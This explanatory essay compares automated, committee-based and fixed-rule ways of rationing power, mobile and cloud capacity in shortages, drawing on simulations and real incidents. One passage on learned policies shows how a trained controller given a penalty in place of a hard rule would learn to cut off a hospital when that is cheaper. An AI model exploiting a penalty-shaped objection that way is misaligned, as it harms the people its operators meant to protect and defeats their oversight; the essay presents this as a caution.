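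But considering the whole network introduces its own bias. Lines lose energy as heat, so a distant town takes more generation to supply than a near one, and cutting it off saves more. Fang, Wang and Ding (2024), in *Equity-aware Load Shedding Optimization*, simulated the effect on a standard test grid with 14 buses, the points where lines, generators and customers connect. They doubled the usual loads and removed the largest generator, which left 440 MW of capacity for 518 MW of demand. With no effective limit on inequality, the program concentrated the cuts on three of the 11 buses with customers, and one of these lost almost all its supply. The same bus would lose out again in a similar emergency because the layout of the network would be the same. A rule that like cases be treated alike would do little for its customers, since no other customers have the same position on the network.

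A program also cannot always find the best answer. *Fairly Wired* (Hartman, Baghel and Segal-Halevi, 2025) proves that maximising the worst-off household's connection time when supply falls short is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every large case quickly.

Suppose three households need 2, 2 and 4 kilowatts (kW), and the supply is 4 kW, half the total. The utility can connect the first two together and then the third, so everyone has power half the time. If the needs are instead 3, 3 and 2 kW, the total is still 8 kW, but no two households fit within the supply, so the worst-off household can have power for at most a third of the time. To tell whether every household can have power half the time, the program must find out whether the list of demands can be split into two groups with equal totals, which is a classic hard problem for long lists.

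For networks without loops, which is how most local grids operate, Hartman and colleagues give a method that is proven to come within any chosen margin of the best answer in a manageable time. The proof assumes that demand and supply stay constant. For many practical problems, commercial solvers offer a similar guarantee, stopping once they can prove that no other allocation would be more than, say, one per cent better. A committee may well reach a good allocation, but it cannot know how far that allocation is from the best one.

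### What a fairer allocation costs

Researchers call the extra loss from adding a fairness rule the "price of fairness". The review *Fairness for distribution network operations and planning* (2026) concludes that future work should make this price clear and deal directly with differences between locations. Several groups have tried to measure it for load shedding, but only in simulations, so their results show how the formulas behave on a model grid and little about how a utility would manage with them.

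Fang and colleagues calculated the share of its demand that each bus lost, and then the Gini coefficient of those shares. This common measure of inequality is 0 when every bus loses the same share and 1 when a single bus bears the whole cut. The coefficient was about 0.8 when the program only minimised cost. Capping it at 0.05 spread the cuts widely, but total cost rose by 1.27 per cent and customers lost another 1.03 MW. These are small increases for avoiding an almost complete blackout in one district.

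Sundar and colleagues got much less comfortable figures. They also used a 14-bus grid, but broke five of its lines at a time, in 9,765 different scenarios. They set the required level of fairness with a number, ε, between 0 and 1. If dᵢ is the cut at load i, and there are n loads, an acceptable plan must satisfy

(1 − ε + ε√n) × √(Σdᵢ²) ≤ Σdᵢ.

Suppose four loads must give up 10 MW in total. If one load gives up all 10, the square root of the sum of the squared cuts is 10, and the plan passes only when ε is 0. If two loads give up 5 MW each, the square root falls to about 7.07 and the plan passes up to an ε of roughly 0.41. If all four give up 2.5 MW, it falls to 5 and the plan passes even when ε is 1.

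Complete equality was possible in only 634 of the 9,765 scenarios. In the worst scenario, an ε of 0.1 increased the total load cut by 24 per cent, and an ε of 0.9 increased it by 402 per cent. These percentages are maximums from badly damaged grids, and they can look very large because the unavoidable cut was small. Fang and colleagues, by contrast, studied a single failure with every line intact.

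The two groups also defined equality differently. Sundar and colleagues equalised cuts in megawatts, while Fang and colleagues equalised them as shares of demand. A village that uses 5 MW can lose half its supply when a city does, but it can't match a city's cut of 40 MW. This difference probably explains some of the gap between their results. Somebody has to choose the definition before the program runs.

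Giving some loads a higher weight does not make an allocation fairer overall. When Sundar and colleagues doubled the weights of two loads, the program moved the cuts to other loads, and the average Gini coefficient fell only from 0.86 to 0.85. Weights can still protect priority loads when fairness is also required. With ε at 0.6, the same weights reduced the two loads' share of the total cut from 17.9 to 2.5 per cent.

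A badly chosen fairness rule can do damage. In *Sharing the Load*, Kody, West and Molzahn (2022) simulated wildfire shutoffs, in which utilities switch off lines that might start a fire, leaving some places short of power. They simulated ten days of June 2021 on a 73-bus model set in the south-western United States, using Californian demand data and real forecasts of fire risk. Each morning the program received a running total of each place's losses, with older losses counting for less.

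One version of the program penalised cuts more heavily in places that had already lost a lot of power, much like the penalty for past hours on feeder B. It spread the outages more evenly while cutting only one per cent more load and adding 0.3 per cent to the fire risk. Another version minimised the gap between the most and least affected places. With one setting, it made the cuts almost uniform but increased the total load cut by 30 per cent. Kody and colleagues think the program narrowed the gap by cutting power to places that could have kept it.

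Philosophers call this the levelling-down objection: a pure concern for equality counts it as an improvement when some people lose and nobody gains. A committee would be unlikely to black out a town just to make outcomes more equal. But the mistake appeared in a simulation, where it harmed no one, and designers can avoid it by choosing a different rule. Hartman and colleagues use the "leximin" rule, which first does as much as possible for the worst-off household, then for the second worst-off, and so on. Under this rule, a needless cut never counts as an improvement.

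A simpler answer might be to take turns, as in South Australia's rota. In *Solving the fair electric load shedding problem in developing countries*, Oluwasuji, Malik and colleagues (2020) compared turn-taking with optimisation for cutting power to individual homes. They had no suitable Nigerian data, so they took a summer's records from homes in Texas and kept only appliances common in Nigeria. This gave them 367 simulated homes over 2,184 hours. Under their turn-taking rules, no home lost power again until every other home had taken its turn.

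The turn-taking rules gave all homes the same hours of power to within one hour, and the best of these rules connected the worst-off home for 1,764 hours. Two optimisation models allowed gaps of 71 and 123 hours between the best-off and worst-off homes, but connected the worst-off home for 1,922 and 1,920 hours respectively. Every home therefore had power for longer under the optimisation models, even though they shared it less equally.

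The optimisation models also accounted for when people needed electricity. Oluwasuji and colleagues scored each hour of the week by how much a home usually consumed then, so an evening hour could count for more than one in the middle of the night. The worst-off home received 81 to 83 per cent of its total score under optimisation, compared with at most 67 per cent under the simpler rules. These results depend on nearly accurate forecasts of each home's demand and on meters that can disconnect individual homes, and a utility may not have either.

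More recently, researchers have considered whether equal treatment is the right aim. In *Restoring Power Fairly*, Mao, Mehrani and colleagues (2026) distinguish horizontal fairness, which means similar service for everyone, from vertical fairness, which gives more weight to communities that would suffer more from an outage. Their program first produces a plan based on horizontal fairness. It then reduces the worst shortfall, weighted by vulnerability, while guaranteeing each area a set fraction of what the first plan gave it. The operator can also cap the extra cost.

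On a 33-bus grid recovering from a disaster over 24 hours, some of these plans met both fairness targets and cost less than the plan based on horizontal fairness alone. Mao and colleagues used illustrative vulnerability scores and assumed that the operator knew all the damage at the start, so the saving may not carry over to a real disaster. A more practical finding is that when an area's only line is down, no formula for sharing electricity can help that area until a crew repairs the line, so fairness there depends on the order of repairs.

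### Power limits instead of blackouts

When a utility cuts off a feeder, a home running only a refrigerator loses power along with one that is charging two cars. Smart meters make a partial cut possible. *Smart Power Limits* (Reguant and Wagner, 2026) examines a cap on each home's consumption during a shortage as an alternative to rolling blackouts. A home below the cap is unaffected. If a home keeps exceeding it, the supply trips, and the residents have to switch something off before they reconnect. Spanish meters already enforce a contracted maximum in this way, so in an emergency the utility would only have to lower that maximum.

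A cap can also achieve the same saving as a blackout while affecting fewer homes. Let x be a home's consumption and κ the cap. A blackout saves E[x] per affected home on average, while a cap saves E[x | x > κ] − κ, the average amount by which the homes it restricts would exceed it. The cap affects fewer homes if the second figure is larger, which happens when a few homes use far more than the rest.

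Suppose eight homes use 0.5 kW each and two use 3 kW each, for a total of 10 kW. To save 3 kW by random blackouts, a utility would have to disconnect three of the ten homes on average. A cap of 1.5 kW per home saves the same amount and restricts only the two heavy users, who can keep their lights on.

Reguant and Wagner tested power caps as an alternative to blackouts, using hourly records from nearly 1.3 million Spanish households in 2016 and 2017. With a cap of 1.5 kW, the utility would have to include nine homes to avoid blacking out one, but on average fewer than one of the nine would use enough power to reach the cap. Applying this cap to every home would save only about 13 per cent of household demand, so deeper shortages need tighter caps. With a cap of 0.25 kW, the utility would have to include two homes to avoid blacking out one, and on average about one and a half of the two would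 reach the cap at some point during the day.

The way a utility sets the cap determines who bears the burden. A uniform cap is more likely to restrict richer households, because they tend to use more electricity. A cap set as a percentage of each home's contracted maximum is more likely to restrict poorer households, because richer ones often pay for a higher maximum than they need. A percentage cap therefore lets richer households buy protection, much as priority pricing would. In parts of Spain, however, poorer households are more likely to rely on electric heating, so even a uniform cap can fall on them if it is high enough to restrict only very heavy users.

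These figures come from a simulation that applied caps to past consumption. The hourly records it used do not show the short surges that occur when a refrigerator or air conditioner starts, although the meters allow brief excesses. Empty homes are a more serious problem. If the supply trips while the residents are out, it may stay off until they return, and the food in the freezer spoils. If enough people are away, the cap has much the same effect as a blackout. Reguant and Wagner suggest that minor changes to homes' electrical panels could let utilities reconnect them remotely after the shortage. They also mention a 2024 French pilot with 115,000 customers, so the technology has been tried outside simulations.

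### Data centres that slow down on request

Some computing work can wait, which makes data centres good candidates for partial cuts in power. In May 2025 the software company Emerald AI, with partners including Oracle, Nvidia and the local utility Salt River Project, tested this on 256 graphics processors in a commercial data centre in Phoenix, Arizona. The engineers sorted the jobs by how much delay each could tolerate. When the grid was under strain, the software slowed or paused the more tolerant jobs and protected the rest. *Turning AI Data Centers into Grid-Interactive Assets* (Colangelo et al., 2025) reports that the cluster's power use fell by 25 per cent for three hours and that the jobs still met their performance guarantees.

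This arrangement splits the allocation sensibly because the utility knows how much power the grid lacks and the data centre's owner knows which jobs can wait. Neither has to explain its whole business to the other. If data centres drawing 240 MW could all cut their demand by the same 25 per cent, they would cover the 60 MW shortage in the worked example, and nobody on the four feeders would lose supply.

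That is far beyond the scale of 256 processors, which together draw well under a megawatt. Larger schemes are planned. Google reduced machine-learning work during three grid events in Omaha in 2024, and in August 2025 it announced agreements to do the same for Indiana Michigan Power and the Tennessee Valley Authority. National Grid, the British transmission company, arranged a trial of Emerald AI's software in London. Nvidia and its partners announced a 96 MW site in Virginia designed for this kind of flexibility.

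The companies that sell or use these systems have an interest in the results, since a data centre that can reduce its demand may get a grid connection sooner. The Phoenix team also chose the mix of jobs, and a payment system can't pause for three hours the way model training can. In a shortage of computing power itself, like the one after the drone strikes in the Gulf, much of the work may be urgent, and someone still has to rank it.

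### Mobile networks

Mobile networks already ration capacity automatically. A base station may decide a thousand times a second which phones can send or receive data, far too fast for a person to take part. Many base stations use a rule called proportional fairness, which divides the speed a phone could get at that instant by its recent average speed and serves the phone with the highest ratio. For example, a phone beside the mast that could get 20 megabits a second and has been averaging 10 has a ratio of 2. A phone at the edge of the coverage area that could get only 2 megabits a second but has been averaging 0.5 has a ratio of 4, so it goes first.

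Over time this rule maximises the sum of the logarithms of everyone's speeds, which is a compromise between maximising total speed and giving everyone the same speed. It belongs to the α-fairness family of formulas, which Mao and colleagues also use for their horizontal plans.

In a disaster, so many phones may try to connect that the base station can't handle even their requests. The standards body 3GPP therefore gave 4G networks a procedure called access class barring. The base station broadcasts a probability, such as 0.3, and a waiting time. Each ordinary phone draws a random number between 0 and 1. If the number is below 0.3, the phone may try to connect. Otherwise, it waits before drawing again. The operator can exempt phones that belong to emergency services or utilities, and emergency calls have their own setting. Nobody has to choose between callers, because the draw and the exemptions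 determine which phones may try to connect.

The network can also take capacity back from phones that are already connected. Each connection has a priority level from 1 to 15 and two settings, which determine whether it can displace other connections and whether they can displace it. When a cell is full, a paramedic's call can interrupt someone's film stream. Software can also move phones from a crowded mast to a quieter one, or tilt the antennas of neighbouring masts to cover for one that has failed.

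Mobile networks are probably the best evidence that automated allocation can work at scale, because they use it every day. But a caller who loses one random draw for capacity can try again within seconds or minutes, and over many draws the luck evens out. A district that loses power for a winter evening gets no such second chance, so the success of mobile networks supports automating decisions that cause small, repeated losses much better than those that cause large, rare ones.

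### Learned policies

An optimiser searches for an answer when the shortage occurs, whereas most of the computation for a learned policy happens beforehand, during training. A program tries a great many actions on a simulated grid, receives a score for the results, and gradually adjusts its internal numbers to earn higher scores. Engineers then install the finished policy. In an emergency, the policy converts the latest readings into an action almost immediately, without searching.

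A policy trained in advance is attractive when searching for the best action would take too long. After some faults, for example, air-conditioner motors stall and draw so much current that the voltage can't recover unless operators or automatic controls cut load within seconds. In *Adaptive Power System Emergency Control Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Huang and colleagues (2020) trained a policy for such cases, rewarding it for voltage recovery and penalising it for cutting load. They tested it only in simulation.

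The four-feeder example shows what a utility gives up for that speed. An optimiser can treat supplying the hospital on D as a constraint that no saving can override. Training often turns the same instruction into a penalty, say $50,000 for cutting D. This works when B is available, because cutting D costs $194,000 including the penalty, while cutting B and C costs $150,000. When B has reached its six-hour limit, the alternative is to cut A and C for $210,000, so a policy that minimises cost will learn to cut off the hospital. Nobody wrote that exception, and it may go unnoticed until it applies.

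A larger penalty would fix this case, but the engineers can't be sure that it would fix every other case. They can add a separate check that blocks any command to disconnect D, which amounts to going back to a written rule. Changing the criteria is also harder with a learned policy. Raising the six-hour limit to eight means editing one number and rerunning an optimiser, but a learned policy may have to be retrained and retested. The argument that automation makes trade-offs visible therefore applies to optimisers but mostly not to learned policies. The argument for learned policies rests on speed, and it is most convincing where the aim is technical, such as restoring voltage, and people have already decided whom to protect.

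## The case for rules and contracts fixed in advance

Supporters of the third position want the debate over whom to protect to take place before there is a shortage. During the shortage, a relay, a controller or a billing system applies the result, and nobody has discretion to change it. An optimiser also uses criteria that people set beforehand, but it produces its list of feeders only during the event. With a fixed priority order, a household can look up its own street months earlier.

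That notice lets customers prepare. A nursing home manager who knows that her feeder may lose power can buy a generator, while the German companies that asked for their place in the order in 2022 had to guess. A fixed order also protects the people who carry it out from pressure to make exceptions. If a mayor calls during a blackout, the controller can truthfully say that she has no authority to spare his district.

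People may also judge a rule more fairly when they do not know whether it will hurt them. John Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* (1971) builds on this idea by asking which principles people would choose if they did not know their place in society. A list of feeders meets this condition only in part, because residents do not know when the next shortage will come but do know which street they live on. Influential residents can therefore lobby while the list is still a draft.

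### Under-frequency load shedding

Electricity companies apply this approach most strictly in under-frequency load shedding, which uses fixed relays. NERC's *Automatic Underfrequency Load Shedding*, the North American standard for these schemes, treats them as a last resort to stop a fall in frequency.

The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT) runs most of that state's grid at 60 cycles a second, or 60 hertz (Hz). Under ERCOT's *Nodal Operating Guides* (2026), relays must cover at least 25 per cent of the load at all times. The scheme works as follows:

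1. Before any emergency, network companies choose the circuits, set each relay to a particular frequency, and spread the circuits geographically so that no one area bears most of the cut.
2. A large power station fails and the frequency starts to drop. At 59.3 Hz, the relays set to that level disconnect at least 5 per cent of the load. They may wait up to half a second, and the whole operation, including opening the breakers, must take no more than two-thirds of a second.
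3. If the frequency keeps falling, relays set to lower levels disconnect more. Once they have cut enough, the frequency stops falling and the remaining relays stay closed.
4. Network companies then restore supply in coordination with ERCOT. In the meantime they may rotate the outage among customers, but they need ERCOT's approval to reduce the total.

ERCOT is replacing three large load-shedding stages with five smaller ones, which take effect no earlier than 1 October 2026. Each percentage is a minimum total that includes the load relays have already cut at higher frequencies.

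| Frequency | Total cut, older stages | Total cut, revised stages |
|---|---|---|
| 59.3 Hz | 5% | 5% |
| 59.1 Hz | 5% | 10% |
| 58.9 Hz | 15% | 15% |
| 58.7 Hz | 15% | 20% |
| 58.5 Hz | 25% | 25% |

Nobody has to estimate how much generation has failed, because the frequency goes on falling until the relays have cut enough. Suppose customers are using 60,000 MW and the grid loses 4,800 MW, or 8 per cent, that no reserve can replace. Under the older stages, the relays at 59.3 Hz cut 3,000 MW, which is too little, and the next stage raises the total to 9,000 MW. Under the revised stages, the relays at 59.1 Hz bring the total to 6,000 MW and the fall stops there. The smaller steps spare customers using 3,000 MW from an unnecessary outage. (The example ignores the slight drop in consumption as motors slow down.)

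The relays also have to act before the power stations' own protection does. In Texas, conventional generators may disconnect after nine minutes at 59.4 Hz, but after only 30 seconds at 58.4 Hz, so the last relays act at 58.5 Hz. If the frequency keeps falling after that, no prepared stages remain and ERCOT has to decide what to do next.

The frequency can also settle at a low level without reaching the next stage of load shedding. For this case, ERCOT has designed extra relays that each cut another 1.5 per cent of load after 90, 120 and 150 seconds at 59.5 Hz.

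The more load a utility must put on under-frequency relays, which disconnect customers automatically, the fewer customers it can protect. In Texas, up to 75 per cent of load can be left off the relays. National Grid ESO's *The Serviced Grid Code* (2023) required network companies to cover at least 60 per cent of peak demand in England and Wales, and 40 per cent in Scotland. In Western Australia, AEMO's *UFLS Requirements* (2023) set five stages of 15 per cent each, which leaves 25 per cent of the load for hospitals, water pumps and everything that shares a line with them.

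### How a feeder comes to be protected

A utility can spare a hospital only if somebody has recorded which feeder the hospital is on. The American Public Power Association's *Electric System Load Shedding Practices and Considerations Amid Increased Extreme Weather Events* includes the procedure of Lincoln Electric System, a public utility in Nebraska whose staff place critical sites in two tiers. Tier 1 is for public services whose loss for more than two hours could have serious consequences, and Tier 2 is for important services whose loss would do less immediate harm. Candidates include hospitals, fire stations, dialysis centres, prisons, water pumps and the pumping stations that send gas to power plants.

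The staff use their best judgement, with advice from the agency in charge of the site when they can get it. Fixed rules therefore depend on judgement too, but the staff exercise it months before anyone loses power, when they have time to check the facts.

The utility then has to turn a list of sites into a list of feeders. Powercor, a distributor in the Australian state of Victoria, reviews its customers every year and gives high priority to areas with critical customers. Because Powercor switches off whole feeders, a hospital's priority also protects the flats and the hairdresser on the same feeder, while someone on a ventilator three streets away may lose supply. Powercor advises customers who depend on life-support equipment to have their own plan.

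When a utility spares some districts from power cuts, the others lose power for longer. Suppose a city has 100 feeders of 10 MW each and must cut 150 MW all day. If all the feeders take turns, each is off for 15 per cent of the time. If the utility protects 40 of them, 15 of the other 60 have to be off at any moment, so each of those is off for 25 per cent of the time. If it protects 70, the remaining 30 are each off for 50 per cent of the time. Each addition to the protected list may look reasonable on its own, so a utility needs some discipline to keep the list short.

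Better wiring can help a utility protect critical customers from power cuts without also exempting their neighbors. Some major hospitals in Powercor's area, for example, have their own feeders. Before the winter storm of February 2021, Lincoln Electric System surveyed its customers to find out which had backup generators.

### Priority on telephone networks

Telephone companies can separate users much more finely than utilities can, so governments have been able to write priority orders for individual people and lines instead of districts.

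The United States has two services that give urgent calls priority. Users of the Government Emergency Telecommunications Service (GETS) dial an access number and enter a personal code. On mobile networks, approved users of the Wireless Priority Service (WPS) dial a short code before the number. WPS has five priority levels, which from highest to lowest cover national leaders; military and disaster commanders; people directing police and public health work; utilities and other public services; and people managing long-term recovery.

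In the basic form of both services, a priority call moves ahead of ordinary calls and takes the next free channel, without cutting anyone off. One method designed for WPS gives official calls about one in four of the channels that come free and leaves the rest to the public, so a surge of official calls cannot shut everyone else out.

FirstNet, a network that AT&T built for American emergency services under a 2017 contract, lets police, fire and ambulance crews displace ordinary customers when a mast is full. Engineers call this pre-emption. The network does not displace emergency calls to 911. It leaves some room for judgement, because local commanders can temporarily raise the priority of other users, such as a crew repairing power lines.

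Restoration priority applies when equipment has failed. Under the Telecommunications Service Priority (TSP) programme, organisations such as hospitals and 911 centres register particular lines beforehand, and a federal office gives each line a level from 1 to 5. After a flood, the telephone company must repair the registered lines first, in order of level, so its engineers do not have to decide during the emergency whether a hospital or an air traffic centre comes first.

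Britain's Mobile Telecommunication Privileged Access Scheme (MTPAS) works through special SIM cards in emergency responders' phones. The list of users is fixed, but people still decide when to activate the scheme. A senior police officer warns the mobile companies of a major incident, and the companies can activate it if their networks become congested.

That decision went badly under the scheme's predecessor, after the London bombings of 7 July 2005. City of London Police asked the mobile company O2 to restrict its network around Aldgate station, although the group coordinating the response across London had decided against it. A London Assembly inquiry reported in 2006 that the restriction lasted more than four hours and blocked hundreds of thousands of calls, possibly over a million.

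### The Santa Clara firefighters

An ordinary commercial contract can also ration capacity in a disaster, even if nobody meant it to set priorities. In the summer of 2018, the Santa Clara County fire department sent a command vehicle to the Mendocino Complex fire, which became the largest California had recorded. The vehicle used a Verizon mobile connection to track crews and equipment. Verizon sold the plan as unlimited but slowed the connection once the vehicle had used 25 gigabytes in a month.

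In a court declaration that August, Anthony Bowden, the county's fire chief, said the connection had slowed to one two-hundredth of its earlier speed or less, which left the vehicle almost unable to do its job. When his staff asked Verizon to lift the limit, its representatives told them to move to a plan that cost more than twice as much. The crew kept working by using other agencies' connections and their own phones.

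Verizon's billing system limited the firefighters' data automatically, without anyone at the company deciding that they should wait. It counted gigabytes under a contract that treated a command vehicle at a fire the same as an office. Verizon did have a practice of lifting limits for emergency services, and it admitted that its staff should have done so here. But that exception applied only if a firefighter called and the employee who answered recognised the emergency.

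The Verizon case is a strong argument against leaving commercial rules to run unattended, but a weaker one against fixed rules in general, because a rule that exempts emergency services from data speed limits is just as automatic. Verizon soon lifted its limits for emergency services on the west coast, and in 2019 California banned mobile companies from slowing their data during a declared emergency.

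### Which cloud customers come first

Cloud companies rarely publish which customers they will serve first in a shortage. Microsoft did so on 21 March 2020, as COVID-19 closed offices and schools and their staff moved online. If a region ran short, Microsoft would give top priority for new capacity to emergency services, health and emergency management, critical government infrastructure, and the core functions of Teams, its video-meeting software, for people working from home (Microsoft, 2020).

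A week later, Microsoft had kept the same criteria and begun to ration capacity. It limited free offers to keep capacity for existing customers, and capped some resources for new subscribers, who could ask for more. It also lowered the video resolution in Teams and checked less often whether users were online. In several regions, including western Europe and southern Britain, the success rate for customers starting some kinds of machine fell below the usual 99.99 per cent. Microsoft reported no significant disruption, so the criteria were never severely tested.

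Microsoft's list covered only new capacity, so it did not provide for taking machines away from existing customers. It also did not rank the customers in its top group, so if an ambulance service and a government department had both needed the last machines in a region, staff would have had to choose between them.

After the drone strikes in the Gulf in March 2026, AWS announced priorities among its services rather than its customers. It put its main storage and database services first because many others depend on them (Goel, 2026, *Amazon Web Services' data centres in UAE, Bahrain damaged by drone strikes*). At one point, customers could not start new machines anywhere in the Emirates region, according to TahawulTech. AWS later limited the rate of new launches and planned to relax the limit as capacity returned, according to the status updates in IsDown's *Increased Error Rates*.

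This order makes technical sense, since restoring a database also restores everything built on it, but it doesn't put a hospital ahead of a games company. Customers' own preparations probably mattered more. Haranas (2026), in *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*, reported that by September AWS had given up on recovering data held only in one of its three Emirates zones, and that its Bahrain region was offline. Most customers had restarted in other regions, from backups or by copying data they could still reach.

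### Setting aside shares

If a priority order puts everyone in one group ahead of everyone in the next, the first group may take everything in a severe shortage. A Minnesota panel on pandemic ethics warned in 2010 that key workers with first claim on ventilators might use up most of the supply.

In *Fair Allocation of Vaccines, Ventilators and Antiviral Treatments* (2020), the economists Parag Pathak, Tayfun Sönmez, Utku Ünver and Bumin Yenmez proposed a reserve system, which divides the supply into shares and gives each share its own priority order. A state might set aside some vaccine doses for health workers and some for poor districts, and leave the rest open to all. Massachusetts similarly set aside a fifth of its COVID-19 vaccines for hard-hit communities in 2021.

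How much a group receives depends on more than the size of its reserved share. Suppose a cloud company has ten machines left and reserves four for hospitals. Everyone may compete for the other six, and the company ranks all applicants by urgency. Four hospitals rank highest, followed by six businesses and then four more hospitals.

If the company fills the reserved machines first, the top four hospitals take them and the six businesses take the open ones, so hospitals get four machines. If it fills the open machines first, the top four hospitals and two businesses take those, and the other four hospitals take the reserved ones. Hospitals then get eight machines, although the company still reserves four. Pathak and colleagues showed that, under their assumptions, a group does at least as well when officials fill its reserved share later.

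Institutions have misjudged how much it matters whether reserved or open places are filled first. Boston reserved half the places at each state school for children who lived nearby, but filled those places first. Pathak, Sönmez and two other economists later found that local children got hardly more places than they would have without a reserve. Anyone who publishes a reserve should therefore also publish the order in which places are filled.

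Reserves work best for resources that come in many separate units, such as processors, vaccine doses or mobile channels. The WPS method that leaves three of every four free channels to the public is effectively a reserve.

### Letting customers choose their place

All the rules so far require somebody to judge how badly each user needs the resource. In *Priority Service* (1987), the economists Hung-po Chao and Robert Wilson proposed letting customers judge this for themselves. The utility offers contracts at different prices, and in a shortage it cuts off customers on the cheapest contract first and those on the most expensive last.

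Let v be what a customer loses from each missing kilowatt-hour (kWh), q the chance of an interruption, and p the price per kWh. A sensible customer picks the contract with the lowest p + qv. Suppose a basic contract carries a one per cent chance of interruption, while a firm contract carries none but costs two cents more per kWh. The firm contract is worth buying only if

0.01 × v > $0.02, or v > $2.

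A household that would lose $1 in a power cut takes the basic contract, while a bakery that would lose $5 pays for the firm one. In a shortage, the utility cuts off the household and avoids the larger loss, without having to ask customers what they would lose. Chao and Wilson also found that a few classes of contract achieve most of the benefit, so the utility need not offer many.

Contracts fixed in advance address the Bundesnetzagentur's problem, which was that it could not find out enough about individual companies. They might even save the glassworks in the earlier example, because the drug company knows where its bottles come from and could pay for the glassworks to have a firm contract. But the residents of half a city are unlikely to buy priority together for their water pumps, so public services still need rules to protect them.

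Versions of priority service already exist. Under interruptible tariffs, factories pay less for electricity in return for accepting cuts. ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, pays some large users to have relays that disconnect them when the grid's frequency falls to 59.7 Hz, before compulsory cuts begin. Cloud companies sell cheap "spot" machines that they can take back at short notice, which is two minutes at AWS.

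Customers do not always honour priority contracts, so the contracts are only as reliable in a crisis as the government's willingness to enforce them. Californian companies had been on interruptible tariffs for years with few interruptions. During the state's electricity crisis in the winter of 2000–01, utilities asked them to cut their use so often that many paid penalties or asked to leave the tariffs, and in January 2001 the state regulator suspended the penalties.

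Priority contracts are practical mainly for large users with their own switches, or where smart meters can limit single homes. Elsewhere, a household that shares a feeder with a bakery on a firm contract gets the same protection free and has no reason to pay for it. National Grid ESO's code bases cuts on the physical network, regardless of customers' contracts, because each supplier's customers are scattered across many local grids. Even for large users, priority contracts can be contentious. PJM, which runs the largest grid in the United States, met opposition to a plan to put new data centres on such terms.

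### Whether payment favours the rich

Chao and Wilson's v has the same flaw as an optimiser's cost figures based on what customers would pay, because it depends on wealth as well as need. A family that can't afford another two cents per kWh takes the basic contract even if it keeps insulin in the refrigerator, while a rich neighbour may pay more to keep a swimming pool warm.

Defenders reply that the family gets something in return. Suppose a utility must cut off one of two homes for an hour. The outage would cost the first home $1 or the second $5. If the utility tosses a coin, the first home's expected loss is 50 cents and the second's is $2.50. If the second home instead pays the first $1.50 to go without power, the first gains 50 cents overall and the second loses $1.50. Both homes, including the poorer one, do better than with the coin toss.

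The reply works when the loss is an hour of television. It is much weaker when a low price reflects poverty and the risk is to someone's health, or when a landlord signs the contract and keeps the discount. Defenders can also point out that rich households already protect themselves with batteries and generators, but that is a poor reason to let them buy priority in the public system as well.

A better answer is to guarantee everyone a minimum before trading starts. In *Transactive Emergency Power Allocation*, Mukherjee, Maharjan and Hardy (2023) designed a scheme that gives each customer a basic allocation, which they may then trade according to their preferences. Most such markets allocate power only by willingness to pay. In a simulated 12-hour shortage on a model local grid, every customer could run high-priority equipment, such as a refrigerator, throughout.

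For example, if each home starts with 1 kW, a home with an electric oven might buy half a kilowatt from a neighbour who is going out. The neighbour sells only if the payment is worth more to them than the power. A utility could bar customers from selling their last few hundred watts, which would keep a refrigerator running even in a home that badly needs the money. Like a power cap, the scheme needs smart meters. It has worked in a simulation, but tired and anxious people might not trade sensibly in a real emergency.

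### Cases the rules miss

Hart's objection applies fully to rules that nobody may change. Before the February 2021 storm, Austin Energy, a public utility in Texas, had two tiers of critical load and software to rotate outages among everyone else. According to the American Public Power Association, ERCOT sometimes called for further cuts every 30 minutes, and the utility soon exhausted its list of circuits to cut. Its staff then had to improvise by cutting circuits that the plan had kept for under-frequency relays, asking downtown businesses to use less power, and warning sensitive factories before disconnecting them.

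Some lists were also wrong from the start because Texas utilities had left off gas sites that supplied power stations. Supporters of fixed rules can reply that a committee working from the same records would probably have made the same mistake. Discretion helps only when the decision-maker knows something that the people who wrote the rule did not.

Rule writers can also set out the exceptions in advance. A good rule specifies when it stops applying and who then takes over, as ERCOT does for frequencies below 58.5 Hz and FirstNet does by letting commanders raise a user's priority. Austin's plan assumed that the feeders on its list would be enough to cover the shortage. It could have provided for a longer shortage by naming the next group of feeders, or at least the person who would choose them.

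When fixed rules fail, the remedy is to revise them, which can be slow. Texas's utility commission approved the five smaller relay stages in October 2023, almost three years before they could take effect, according to ERCOT's *OTWG June 2024 Minutes* (2025). That delay is tolerable for relay settings because the physics of a falling frequency does not change. Lists of critical customers go out of date much faster, as clinics move and factories change hands. The American Public Power Association recommends that utilities update these lists regularly.

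## Whether there is time to deliberate

Rules for allocating power can take years to revise, but the relays that apply them must act in less than a second. One argument for automation is that machines have to do the allocating because a committee can't meet while the grid's frequency is falling. Whether this is right depends on how long an emergency lasts and what people still have to decide once it has begun.

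The time available runs from the first sign of trouble to the point where the system fails or the damage becomes permanent. In that time somebody has to notice the problem, choose a response, pass on the order and operate the switches. In Adelaide in 2017, the last two steps took seven minutes to cut off the first customer, so the same procedure would have been too slow in an emergency that allowed only two minutes.

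The table sorts emergencies by this measure and shows which of the three decisions people can still make during the event.

| Time available | Examples | Set the criteria | Apply them | Carry out the cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds | Britain 2019, Virginia 2026 | No | No | No, but they can control reconnection |
| Minutes | Texas, early on 15 February 2021 | No | They can choose the size of the cut | Yes, from a prepared list |
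| Hours | Nebraska, February 2021 | Small changes, such as shorter rotations | Yes | Yes |
| Days | Gas shortages, forecast heatwaves | Yes, within the law | Yes | Yes |

A single event can fall under several rows in turn. Texas had a week of warning, then a few minutes in which the grid nearly collapsed, then days of power cuts.

### Seconds

At 16:52:33 on Friday 9 August 2019, lightning struck a high-voltage line north of London. Protective equipment cleared the fault in less than a tenth of a second. But within about a second, an offshore wind farm, part of a gas power station and many small generators had cut their output by a total of 1,481 MW. The system operator was holding about 1,000 MW of fast reserve, enough to replace the largest single source.

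According to National Grid ESO's *Technical Report on the events of 9 August 2019* (2019), the reserve stopped the fall in frequency at 49.1 Hz. The frequency was recovering when, at 16:53:31, the gas power station lost another 210 MW. Eighteen seconds later the frequency had fallen to 48.8 Hz, and relays cut off about 1.1 million customers, or 931 MW of demand.

Nobody could have chosen among those customers in 18 seconds, or even in the 76 seconds since the lightning. Human controllers then called on more generation and returned the frequency to 50 Hz by 16:57:15. Local network companies may not reconnect customers after an automatic cut until the system operator tells them to, and the controllers gave these instructions in steps between 16:58 and 17:16. Everyone had power again by 17:37.

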